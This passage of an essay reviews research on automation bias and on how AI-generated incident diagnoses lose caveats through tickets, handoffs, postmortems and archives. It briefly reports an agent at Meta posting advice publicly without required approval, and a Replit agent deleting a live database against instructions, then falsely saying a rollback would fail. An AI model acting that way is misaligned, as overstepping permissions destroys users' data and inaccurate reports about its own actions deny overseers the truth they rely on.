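To find out what these people had seen, Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked about the readings. Eleven students had accepted it, and six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not report the readings correctly. Three said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, as it would have been if the diagnosis were right, when it was much lower. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis,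 but could not clearly explain why he had accepted it anyway.

The percentages come from only eleven people, but the result agrees with the first experiment. It also weakens a common kind of evidence that somebody has reviewed a diagnosis, a log showing that an engineer opened the right dashboard during the incident. The engineer may still have seen what the diagnosis led them to expect.

Half of the 88 students had seen one wrong diagnosis earlier in the session. Two of these 44 accepted the later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the other 44. This is one reason to include wrong diagnoses in training.

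The students had an easier task than most recipients of AI diagnoses because they knew all nine possible faults and had every reading on one screen. A support worker without access to the cluster has no readings to check and can only accept the diagnosis, reject it or ask someone else. But engineers at work have colleagues to ask and real consequences to consider, and they may know a tool's weaknesses after months of use. The percentages are therefore a poor forecast for any particular team. The finding more likely to apply elsewhere is that trained people can miss a contradiction after a run of correct answers, even with the evidence in front of them.

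### Fatigue and time pressure

An engineer who receives a diagnosis at three in the morning is usually tired and in a hurry, but in the simulated plant, tiredness made people more careful. Thirty-two students each worked one session during the day and another between four and eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. The aid gave a wrong diagnosis near the end of each student's second session. Seven of the 16 students who received it during the day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who received it at night.

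At night, the students opened 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% during the day, and took about three seconds longer to respond to each diagnosis. They probably knew that they were tired and compensated for it. The extra care slowed their reactions in a side task. Students who had used the most automated version of the aid also had more trouble at night when they had to work by hand again.

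The groups were small, and the students were staying up late for an experiment, not waking up to an alert with customers waiting. Palcuie describes having about half a second to go from asleep to running an incident, which leaves little time to compensate.

Time pressure has a less reassuring effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. They judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI's estimate in view. Half the images had a ten-second countdown.

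On average, the AI brought the specialists' estimates closer to the truth, but they also adopted some of its mistakes. One kind of genetic test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, a specialist who had been correct alone switched to a wrong estimate after seeing a wrong one from the AI. In 29 others, a specialist who had been wrong alone switched to a correct estimate after seeing a correct one from the AI.

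The countdown did not make the harmful reversals more frequent, with 19 in each half of the assessments. It seems to have made them worse, because the resulting estimates missed the truth by 27.8 percentage points on average, compared with 19.4 without a countdown. Rosbach and colleagues explain this by the anchoring effect, the pull of a number that a person has already seen. They modelled each final estimate as a weighted sum of the specialist's first estimate and the AI's:

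final estimate ≈ constant + a × own estimate + b × AI estimate

Without the countdown, specialists gave their own number a weight of 0.57 and the AI's number a weight of 0.41. Under the time pressure of the countdown, the weights were nearly equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. An on-call engineer who reads that a service needs "about 40% more capacity" may likewise be swayed by the figure, even while doubting it.

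The 7% should not be compared with the 43% from the control room. It is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right or the specialist had already been wrong, while the 43% is a share of people who faced a wrong diagnosis. Some of the 38 reversals may also have had nothing to do with the AI, because people who estimate the same image twice sometimes give different answers. Rosbach and colleagues could not measure how often this happened because they had no group that repeated the task without the AI.

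### The errors that people miss

A recipient's chance of catching an error depends heavily on the kind of error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people in the United States check figures on greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the AI's suggestions themselves, so they knew where the mistakes were. Participants caught 82% of spelling mistakes, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could recognize only by understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions.

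A wrong diagnosis can contain any of these. A recipient with access to the system can compare a pod name or memory limit with the original record, much as these participants compared numbers. An error in the mechanism is more like the third kind, because the recipient has to know how the system works to notice it. If they check all the names and numbers and find them correct, they still have little evidence that the explanation connecting them is right.

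Participants did not slow down for wrong suggestions, spending an average of 54 seconds on them and 55 on correct ones. Neither a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants nor a run of three wrong suggestions at the start made a meaningful difference. The lack of effect from early mistakes seems to conflict with the control-room result, where one early failure made people more careful. This is possibly because a wrong repair in the plant left the alarm on, so the students discovered the failure, while the people checking emissions apparently had no such signal.

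The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this experiment as evidence that people are less likely to correct an AI when correction takes extra effort. Half of the participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion, and they rejected fewer suggestions. But they also rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others. Requiring people to propose an alternative cause before rejecting a diagnosis could therefore discourage both careless and justified objections.

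### Whether expertise protects

Palcuie thinks newcomers will "immediately be swayed" by Claude's capacity explanation, which he rejects because he has seen too many lost caches. But he also describes a teammate who had been on the team for two or three months, with no on-call training, and used Claude to read the logs of a different failure. The teammate found the exact line of code before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of logs by hand. In Palcuie's view, the newcomer was faster because he or she was not slowed by old habits. Newcomers can therefore gain the most from a correct diagnosis while being the least able to recognise a wrong one.

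How novices use a model may also matter. *Who's the Leader?* (2025) studied novices who debugged machine-learning code with ChatGPT. Those who asked it for general guidance and left the work to it generally did worse, and accepted wrong answers more often, than those who used it to carry out their own plans. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) reports on discussions with software engineering students. Several knowingly accepted that the AI might be wrong and carried on with information they could not fully process. One student described a database request that failed because a time was in the wrong format. The first model kept explaining the error and applying fixes, all of them wrong, and the student found the cause only after switching to another model.

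Expertise helps in some of the experiments. Among the pathology specialists, those with more experience relied less on the AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its number), specialists with more than 15 years in the field scored about 0.18 lower in the statistical model than those with less than five. Only two of the 28 specialists were in the least experienced group, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

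ARGUS provides a more direct example. Two graders marked its ten reports on three criteria each, and a practising on-call engineer then settled their disagreements. The engineer also lowered four marks where both graders had agreed that the report fully met the criterion. In one case, both graders had accepted as sound a recommendation to check the connection to Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys, although nothing in the evidence pointed to Vault.

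Other evidence suggests the opposite. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found automation bias in both novices and experts, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss a problem the automation had not flagged. It also describes how operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system in the 2003 Iraq War complied with its threat classifications even though they had seen that some of its displays were wrong. The system hit two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members.

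The type of task may explain part of the disagreement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) looked at 13 studies, nine of which found automation bias. The four that did not had all tested experts on tasks that matched their own work, while several of the others used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. On this evidence, a senior engineer has some protection against automation bias when diagnosing a familiar service, but less on somebody else's. However, the engineers who used ARGUS thought it saved the most time on systems they did not know.

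Knowledge of AI is different from knowledge of the system. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study of national-security decisions, found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. The study compared different people, so it does not prove that a short course on AI would make someone more trusting, but it suggests that a recipient who uses a chatbot every day has not necessarily learned when to doubt a diagnosis.

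### Rejecting a diagnosis that is right

Some recipients make the opposite mistake and ignore correct advice, which researchers call under-reliance. In the emissions experiment, people with a negative view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. One suggestion about BlackBerry was right, but seeing why required knowing two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants handled it correctly. In the webhook case, a recipient who finds 256Mi in the template and dismisses a true report of 16Mi makes the same mistake.

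The pathology specialists, too, seemed reluctant to accept AI estimates that contradicted their own, whether or not the AI was right. In *Who's the Leader?*, novices who kept control of the debugging more often ignored ChatGPT when it was correct. Keeping control therefore reduces the risk of following wrong advice but increases the risk of ignoring correct advice.

Under-reliance prolongs an outage. If an engineer dismisses a correct diagnosis and takes another 30 minutes to reach the same conclusion, an outage that costs $50,000 an hour costs $25,000 more. A team that tries to prevent automation bias by telling everybody to distrust the tool may cause such delays often, since most diagnoses from a good tool are right.

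People who distrust an aid can also keep using it and check it more carefully. In the second control-room experiment, a single wrong diagnosis at the start of a session sharply reduced the students' trust, and it took about 20 correct ones to restore it. Meanwhile, they kept using the aid but opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for students who had not seen it fail. They kept checking just as thoroughly after their trust recovered. They could do this because they had the readings. Someone who distrusts a diagnosis but has no access to the evidence can only refuse to act on it or find a person who can check it.

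### Two incidents

In March 2026, an employee at Meta asked a technical question on an internal forum. A colleague had an AI agent analyse it, and the agent posted its answer publicly without the required approval. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and this exposed company and user data to Meta staff who had no permission to see it. The exposure lasted almost two hours according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), and more than two according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said nobody had mishandled user data.

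Meta's spokesperson told The Verge that the agent had only posted inaccurate advice, which a human could also have done. The spokesperson added that a footer identified the author as a bot, that the employee knew this, and that the engineer could have avoided the incident by knowing better or doing other checks.

Colleagues also give bad advice, though according to The Verge, a human might have tested this advice further before sharing it. It is hard to expect the engineer to have known better, because people ask questions on a forum when they do not know the answer. The footer identified who had written the advice but gave readers no way to check it.

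The second case, from July 2025, involves Replit, whose AI agent builds software for people who may not be programmers. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, wrote on X that the agent had deleted his project's live database despite instructions to change nothing. When he asked about restoring the data, the agent told him that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, would not work. He tried one anyway, and it worked.

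Lemkin could discover the mistake without understanding the database. He was able to try the rollback, and he had little to lose because the data already appeared to be gone. At Meta, however, following the advice exposed the data.

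## How a wrong diagnosis passes through handoffs and records

The Meta employee who followed bad advice had read the agent's own post, but most people who depend on a diagnosis read someone else's version of it. An on-call engineer copies part of the agent's answer into a ticket, the next shift reads the ticket, a manager reads a summary, and months later another agent may find the postmortem. Each version is usually shorter than the last, and the writer may leave out the information a reader needs to catch a mistake.

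The table follows one hypothetical diagnosis through handoffs and records. The outage resembles those on Palcuie's chart, where requests and errors rose together because servers had lost their cache. The agent's diagnosis was wrong but included caveats. Adding servers then ended the outage, so nobody had an obvious reason to revisit the caveats.

| Record | Text | Lost at this step | Who could still notice |
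|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's answer | "Demand probably exceeded capacity. A lost cache would look the same, and I did not check the cache hit rate. Consider adding servers." Two links to charts | Nothing yet | Anyone who can look up the cache hit rate |
| Ticket | "Probable cause: demand exceeded capacity. Added servers, errors stopped." | The alternative and the missing check | The on-call engineer, who still has the full answer |
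| Shift handoff | "Capacity incident, fixed by adding servers." | "Probable" and the links | The next engineer, if the new servers soon stand idle |
| Management summary | "Growth in usage caused a 40-minute outage." | The fact that an agent proposed the cause | A manager who knows how many customers were online |
| Customer notice | "Unusually high demand affected our service." | The mechanism | Almost nobody |
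| Postmortem | "Root cause: insufficient capacity. Action: buy more servers." | Any sign that the cause was a guess | Reviewers who ask for the evidence |
| Archive | The postmortem, filed under "capacity" | The discussion around it | Whoever maintains the archive |
| Next agent's answer | "This matches an earlier capacity incident. Add servers." | The difference between an old guess and new evidence | The engineer on call that night |

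The people who could check the diagnosis most easily see it first. Later readers have less access, but some know other relevant facts. Even if the manager has never heard of a cache, they can still find out that usage was normal that evening.

The diagnosis also loses its attribution to the agent as people pass it on. A footer identifying the bot stays with the original post, but anyone who copies the text can omit the footer. A reader of the management summary would probably assume that an engineer found the cause.

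### From "possible" to definite

In medicine, diagnostic momentum is the tendency of a working diagnosis to seem more certain as it passes from one clinician to the next without new evidence. One doctor writes "possible pneumonia", a colleague repeats it as "pneumonia", and a third sees no reason to look for anything else.

Language models can make a tentative diagnosis sound definite when they write summaries. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) had three models write short handoff summaries for the next clinician from 1,200 clinical documents in which a program had marked phrases such as "possible pneumonia". The models kept only 50% to 55% of the marked conditions, though a summary is expected to leave some things out. They stated 38% to 42% of the kept conditions as definite, and preserved the original degree of certainty for fewer than half. Changes towards more doubt were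 rare, at about 2%.

When the researchers told the models to preserve uncertain statements, the share that became definite fell to between 24% and 29%. The exact percentages may not apply to hedged diagnoses from newer models, because the models tested were fairly small ones from 2025 and about a third of the marked phrases were plain negations, such as "no evidence of pneumonia". One of the three models classified 78% of marked phrases correctly when asked directly, so it could probably identify many of the hedges it left out.

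BERTScore, which measures similarity in wording and overrated vague diagnoses in CloudIR-Bench, gave these summaries about 82 out of 100. A company that judges its summaries by such a score would miss the problem.

Forms, like summaries, can hide uncertainty about a diagnosis. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that is still weighing several explanations but has to pass on a single answer or fill in a single field, which the next agent treats as settled. *LProp* (2026) adds that later steps then miss the chance to verify what they have inherited. An engineer who is still weighing several explanations has the same problem when a ticket has only one box for "root cause".

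Adding a confidence figure to the box only partly helps. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) points out that the number can be passed on without the information about what it refers to. Suppose an agent was 85% sure which service had failed and much less sure why. If the ticket then reads "capacity problem (85%)", it attaches the agent's confidence about the service to a claim about the cause.

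Small losses add up over several rewrites. If a caveat has an 80% chance of surviving each rewrite, it has a 41% chance of surviving four (0.8⁴). At 60% per rewrite, the chance falls to 13%. These figures assume that each rewrite is independent, which may be too pessimistic, because a caveat that one writer found important will often seem important to the next. The losses add up only because each writer works from the previous version. If all four worked from the agent's original answer, each version would have an 80% chance of containing the caveat.

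### A condition that turns into a remark

Some caveats block an action until a condition is met, such as "Do not close this ticket until somebody has checked the cache." A summary can mention the cache but leave out that the ticket must stay open until someone has checked it.

In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how handoffs between language models affect a required condition. The first model, a reviewer, correctly found that an action lacked something it required, such as security approval for sending a document to an outside company. A second model wrote a handoff, and a third saw only the handoff and chose what to do. When the handoff contained the full condition, the third model never took the forbidden action. Several rounds of compression weakened the condition in 97.2% of handoffs, and the third model took the forbidden action in 31.9% of runs.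 Handoffs that deferred the problem to its owner weakened the condition less often, in 76.7% of cases, but led to the forbidden action in 60.8%.

The text often still mentioned that approval was missing. In one example, the handoff described approval as a formality that could follow later, and the third model acknowledged that it was missing but requested sending anyway.

The researchers then repaired a set of damaged handoffs by adding that the work must stop, what was missing, who could supply it, and what to do in the meantime. The third model recognised the condition in 99.2% of runs, up from 6.2%, and took the forbidden action in none, down from 85.2%. Without the explicit instruction to stop, it recognised the condition in only 40.6% of runs. For the invented outage, this suggests writing "Keep this ticket open until the cache team has checked the hit rate, and keep the extra servers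 until then" instead of "cache hit rate unknown".

These rates are probably higher than in ordinary work, because the tasks were artificial and the third model had instructions to treat the handoff as authoritative and mere caveats as not binding. But many on-call engineers also treat a colleague's handoff as authoritative, since they have little other information.

A good outcome can hide a defective handoff. When Sun and colleagues told the third model to check for authorisation, it took the forbidden action in only 1.6% of runs, although 95.3% of the handoffs were still defective. A team that reviews handoffs only after something has gone wrong would miss most of these defects.

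### Three shifts at Enbridge

People lose information in the same way without AI. On 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge burst near Marshall, Michigan, and the company's control room in Edmonton did not realise for more than 17 hours. *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, reconstructs what each shift knew.

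The pipe burst at 5:58 p.m., in the last minute of a planned shutdown. Within about five minutes, a system that compares the amounts of oil entering and leaving the line raised a severe leak alarm. An analyst on the first shift decided that the cause was column separation, a bubble of vapour in a partly filled pipe. The alarm then cleared, as these alarms do once the oil stops flowing, and the operators stopped worrying about the low pressure at Marshall.

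The second shift arrived at about eight. Enbridge's procedure listed what staff had to tell their successors but did not require them to write it down. The new operator and one of the new shift leads later told investigators that they had not heard about the leak alarm. The operator did know that an upstream pumping station was out of service, and so expected a difficult start.

When he restarted the line at 4:04 a.m., the alarms came back, and a second analyst also diagnosed column separation. The rules allowed ten minutes to clear a column separation, but the shift pumped for about an hour, relying on a draft procedure that Enbridge had not approved. Oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons. The operator told a colleague there that either the line had drained or he had a leak.

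A supervisor joined by telephone, heard the analyst call the alarm false, and recommended another restart. The terminal operator suspected a leak and told the analyst, who dismissed the concern. The second restart lasted half an hour. During the two restarts, staff pumped about 683,000 gallons into the broken pipe, 81% of the total spill.

The third shift was told about the presumed column separation when it took over that morning. Its operator questioned the missing volume, looked up the pressure data from the earlier shifts, and found the large drop at the time of the shutdown. A regional manager was still not convinced and agreed to a third start. Before it began, a gas company employee called to report oil in a creek.

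The analysts' job was to judge whether the alarm was valid. The NTSB found that the second analyst also supplied a cause and a remedy, and in effect led a team that did not look for another explanation. Its members had often seen alarms from column separation, and few had experienced a rupture. Yet throughout, the control room had the data to question the diagnosis. Column separation usually occurs where a pipeline changes height, and the land around Marshall is fairly flat. Past records also showed that leak alarms were rare on this line.

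At the first shift change, the evidence was lost, and the second analyst reached the same wrong conclusion without it. At the second, the operator received the conclusion already formed and found the contradiction only because he went back to the original data. An AI agent can easily end up in the analyst's position, since an engineer who asks it about an alert usually gets a cause and a remedy as well.

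Written handoffs prevent at least the first kind of failure. On Palcuie's team at Anthropic, the on-call engineer records each step of an investigation in a shared channel, which can produce 200 to 400 messages in a London working day. Claude condenses them into a paragraph with links to the discussions. Palcuie thinks this is probably the least complicated benefit of using AI on call. The summary can still omit a doubt, but the incoming engineer can find it by following a link.

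### Summaries for managers and customers

A summary for a manager can easily become too general. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, examined 4,900 summaries of scientific texts by ten language models. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion: leaving out quantities, moving from the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. "Errors rose with requests on Tuesday evening" can become "The service fails under heavy load" and then "The service needs more servers", even though each version sounds like a fair summary of the one before.

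Three of the ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, while the Claude models did so least. For a set of medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in summaries by human experts. Newer models have since replaced all ten, so the rates may differ today.

Asking models for accuracy often made their summaries worse. DeepSeek's rate on medical abstracts rose from 26% to 67% when the prompt told it to avoid inaccuracies, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11% to 4%. Du and colleagues had more success telling models specifically to keep hedges. The two studies used different models and texts, but a precise instruction would probably work better for incident summaries too.

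Customer notices also replace technical language. Du and colleagues had the same models rewrite the clinical documents for patients. With no special instruction, the models kept 33% to 48% of the marked conditions and made 43% to 45% of the ones they kept definite. When told to preserve uncertainty, they still made 34% to 40% definite, a smaller improvement than in the summaries for clinicians.

Translation adds another step for companies with customers in several countries. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) repeatedly translated short English texts into another language and back. One news story was about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a £50,000 car. After ten round trips through Thai, the story was about a bus that had been fined $50,000, and after fifty, the bus was receiving compensation. The researchers used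 a small model from 2024, though, and a real notice is translated only once or twice. Tighter instructions and less randomness in the model's output kept the translations closer to the original.

### Root causes in reports to regulators

Two European Union laws require official incident reports to include the cause. One, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), applies to banks, insurers and other financial firms. After a major incident, a firm notifies its supervisor, sends an intermediate report within 72 hours, and normally sends a final report within a month of the intermediate one. On the final report form, the firm assigns the cause to categories such as malicious action, process failure, system failure, human error or external event, and describes it in words. DORA separately requires firms to identify, document and address the root causes of their incidents.

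The NIS2 directive covers cybersecurity in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. It requires organisations to send a first warning within 24 hours of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. If the incident is still going on by then, they send a progress report and the final report later. Under Article 23, the final report must include the type of threat or root cause "likely to have triggered" the incident.

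NIS2's wording allows a firm to report a cause as probable. DORA's written description also allows this, but the choice of category does not. A firm in a hurry may write the description to match the category. A supervisor can ask for the evidence behind either report. Inside the firm, the compliance officer who fills in the form may be the last person who can ask the engineers whether anyone has confirmed the cause.

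### Postmortems that nobody has checked

A team writes its postmortem after the pressure of the outage has passed, so this is the best opportunity to correct a wrong diagnosis. A postmortem is also tedious to write, and people gladly hand the work to a language model. Palcuie gives Claude the incident's messages, the video call transcript and a template, and gets back a document that is about 80% finished.

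In Palcuie's experience, the root cause is the weakest part of Claude's draft. Claude jumps to one explanation, as it does during incidents, and leaves out contributing factors such as the working practices that let a release cause an outage. It also lacks knowledge that nobody has written down, such as why a team never tested its backup database. Because the draft is readable and convincing, he urges engineers to review it before sharing it. He warns that when such documents spread through a company without human vetting, "there's a loss of truth that happens, and I've seen it."

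His team tells Claude to insert a to-do for a human wherever it is uncertain. A postmortem is not ready for official use until people have resolved every to-do. This preserves doubts that a fluent draft would otherwise hide, and even a manager with no technical knowledge can see when a to-do is still open.

The rule works only if the model can identify where it might be wrong, an ability Palcuie calls imperfect. When caches were lost, Claude repeatedly gave him capacity as the explanation, apparently without flagging any doubt, so a draft about such an outage might have no to-do beside the root cause, where one was needed. Reviewers therefore have to check the root cause even in a draft with no open to-dos.

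Later edits can damage a postmortem that was correct when the team approved it. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested models on editing tasks that can be reversed exactly, such as splitting an accounting ledger into one file per category and merging the files again, so any difference between the first and last versions was damage. Three leading models from early 2026 corrupted an average of 25% of the content after 20 edits, but only 3% to 6% after two, so a short trial would have made the problem look small.

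The damage consisted of a few severe errors that came without warning. Most models handled only Python code without loss. Giving four of the models tools for reading and writing files did not help. The tasks required restructuring whole documents, which is more editing than most postmortems go through, and current models may do better. A company that keeps the approved version of a postmortem can at least compare later versions with it.

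### When the next agent reads the archive

Many agents search past incidents first, so an earlier diagnosis becomes part of the evidence for a new one. Even a correct record can mislead if the system has changed since. In July 2026, CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, published an engineer's account of a day of discussions with senior colleagues in Bengaluru. They thought outdated runbooks, the written instructions for handling known problems, were arguably worse than none because they encourage confident, wrong action. This is an opinion, but it fits what experiments have found about models and the material they receive.

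*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, October 2026) measured how language models treat a false report from another tool. The task was finding security flaws in computer code, not diagnosing incidents. The models judged each function with the help of notes from an analysis program, some of which the researchers had falsified. A false assurance stated that a vulnerable function contained a safety check it lacked, and a false alarm stated that a repaired function lacked a check it had. In both cases, the code itself showed that the note was wrong.

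False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven model configurations, and sometimes raised it because the model looked for the check and found it. False assurances did more harm. Deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions when the notes were true and 64% when they gave false assurances. In a later round, the drop was 13 to 19 percentage points for four of the seven models. Other models hardly changed their verdicts, including some that called nearly every function vulnerable regardless of the notes.

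In its answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it only to check the claims, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. They suggest that the model searches for something when told it is missing, but stops searching when told it is present.

An incident record is full of assurances, such as "database healthy" or "network ruled out". If agents treat these assurances as the models treated the notes, they will tend not to recheck those components. The security analysts in Bono's trial behaved similarly when they accepted wrong "safe" verdicts. People also pass such assurances to one another during an outage. In the CNCF article, an engineer describes being on a 2 a.m. call with eight vendors, whose dashboards all showed that their own part was fine. The cause was in a subcontractor's network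 data, which nobody had connected to any monitoring system.

A warning in the prompt did not reliably solve the problem. Presenting the assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's accuracy by 18 points in a first test, but on new functions the gain was much smaller and could have been chance. Checking the claims in a separate step worked better. One call checked each claim against the code, and the next showed the model which claims the code contradicted. In a test on new functions, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model gained 6 points, which again could have been chance. An incident agent could similarly test the claims in an old record against current telemetry before reasoning from them.

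Plausible errors are the hardest to filter out. Liu and Gao cite an earlier experiment, ClashEval, in which models replaced their own correct answer with incorrect retrieved text in more than 60% of cases. The models did so less often when the text was implausible. A wrong diagnosis in an archive is usually plausible, because the people who filed it believed it.

An agent will often retrieve a wrong record even from a fairly accurate archive. Suppose 15% of the recorded causes are wrong and the agent retrieves three records. The chance that all three are right is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 61%, so the agent receives at least one wrong cause 39% of the time. If a company filed every diagnosis from the hypothetical tool that was right 74% of the time, the figure would be 60%.

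This calculation assumes that the errors are spread evenly, but a search returns similar incidents, which tend to be misdiagnosed in the same way. Suppose the archive is still 85% right overall, but engineers have wrongly filed 60% of its lost-cache outages under "capacity". An agent that investigates a new lost cache and retrieves three of those records will find at least two wrong ones 65% of the time. It may then report that several past incidents support its diagnosis, when all of them repeat one old guess. A field in each record showing whether and how anybody confirmed the cause would let the agent or its reader set the guesses aside.

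## Presenting a diagnosis so that a non-expert can check it

Nobody can record how a cause was confirmed if the diagnosis contained nothing they could check. Many diagnoses are a few fluent paragraphs that a recipient could check only by repeating the investigation. A tool can often present the same findings so that someone with little expertise can check them in a minute or two. More explanation alone does not make a diagnosis this easy to check, and it can make a wrong one more convincing.

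### Explanations that make wrong answers more convincing

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, counts reliance on advice as appropriate if people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. By this standard, an explanation that makes people more likely to accept every diagnosis, correct or not, is no improvement, even if it raises their accuracy because the tool is usually right.

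Language models' explanations often have this effect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. The table shows how often participants answered correctly when the model was wrong.

| What accompanied the model's wrong answer | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sources only | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% |
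| Neither | 21.8% |
| Explanation only | 17.2% |

Sources gave people a way to check the answer, but most of the benefit disappeared when an explanation was added. In a diagnosis, the equivalent of a source is the raw record from the failing system. This suggests putting that record above the prose and keeping the prose short, although the participants were not diagnosing outages. The benefit may also be limited, since even with sources alone, people were wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

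Written reasoning may also reduce the advantage experts have over non-experts when the AI is wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online crowd workers on decisions about tutoring. When they saw only the AI's label and it was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the crowd workers 75.5%. When the label came with written reasoning, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

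*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026), a preregistered experiment, reached a similar result. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and the AI was right in about two-thirds of those. Richer interfaces changed how often people followed correct advice but had no detectable effect on how often they corrected wrong advice.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) found conditions under which explanations do help. Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

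The highlighted route made people follow fewer wrong suggestions on large mazes (50 by 50 squares), but made no notable difference on small and medium ones. A large maze takes a long time to solve by hand, but tracing a finished route is still quick.

The same route written out as directions ("left, up, right") did no better than no explanation, because people had to work through the list and match it to the maze. In another version, the route turned blue where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong suggestion. A diagnostic tool usually cannot mark its own mistakes this way, because it would first have to detect them. But a conventional program can compare every number in a diagnosis with the original record and highlight any that differ.

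Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. When they raised the reward for a correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents, people followed fewer wrong suggestions. The same reasoning gives a rough rule for incidents. A check is worth making if

minutes to check < chance that the diagnosis is wrong × minutes lost by acting on a wrong one.

Suppose a tool is wrong 26% of the time and a wrong repair wastes 20 minutes. A check that always finds the error saves time on average if it takes less than 5.2 minutes. If it finds only half of the errors, the limit is 2.6 minutes. A person can compare two numbers within either limit but can't repeat the investigation that quickly.

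*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people decide only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld collected 29 results from earlier studies. In all five where the explanation made verification possible, people and AI together did better than either did alone. In 21 of the 24 where it did not, they failed to do better. In the remaining three they did better, but they also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. These results support the theory less strongly than they seem to, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves and devised the theory to account for the results.

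Most of the unhelpful explanations showed which features of a case had influenced the AI. A chart with the abnormal stretch highlighted does the same. Seeing which data influenced the tool helps with debugging it, but a reader still cannot tell whether the conclusion is right.

Fok and Weld compare a useful explanation to a certificate in computer science, a proposed solution that is quick to check even if finding it would take extremely long. For example, it can be very hard to colour the points of a large network with three colours so that no two linked points match, but checking a finished colouring only takes one look at each link. A failed check does not rule out the diagnosis, however, because a database can be at fault even if the argument for blaming it is bad.

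### The parts of a checkable diagnosis

The seven parts below follow from this research and from the errors described in earlier sections. Researchers have tested some of the ideas behind them separately, but apparently not the complete form.

The *claim* is one sentence that names the component, what is wrong with it and the effect. It has to be specific enough that an observation could contradict it, which "The database is experiencing issues" is not, because it fits almost any outage. If the cause is unconfirmed, "probably" belongs in this sentence, because people tend to copy only the first sentence into the ticket.

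The *mechanism* is the hardest part for non-experts to judge, much like the emissions errors that took knowledge of the rules to spot. Stating it still helps them, because it has consequences that someone can look for. For example, if a service is slow because it is waiting for a database, its own processor should not be fully occupied.

The *path* lists the components between the fault and the symptom, and when each began to malfunction. A reader without technical knowledge can check that the times are in the right order and that no step is missing. In the Grafana incident, the slow searches were three steps away from the badly indexed field, and a path would have had to begin with the heavy queries or something that explained them.

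*Raw evidence* means the unedited output of a query, together with the exact query and the time it ran. A conventional program should insert this output into the diagnosis, because a language model that types it could invent it. A support worker without access to the system can still use the query by asking a busy engineer to run it and read out the number. This takes the engineer a minute, rather than the half hour needed to check the whole diagnosis.

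The *strongest alternative* is the other cause that fits most of the evidence, presented with an observation that distinguishes it from the diagnosed cause. It should be a serious candidate, because ruling out an implausible cause adds no support for the diagnosis.

A list of *what the tool did not examine* prevents the reader from assuming that anything the diagnosis doesn't mention is working. ARGUS, the Kubernetes assistant that could not inspect the AWS policy responsible for a missing image, should have included AWS in such a list.

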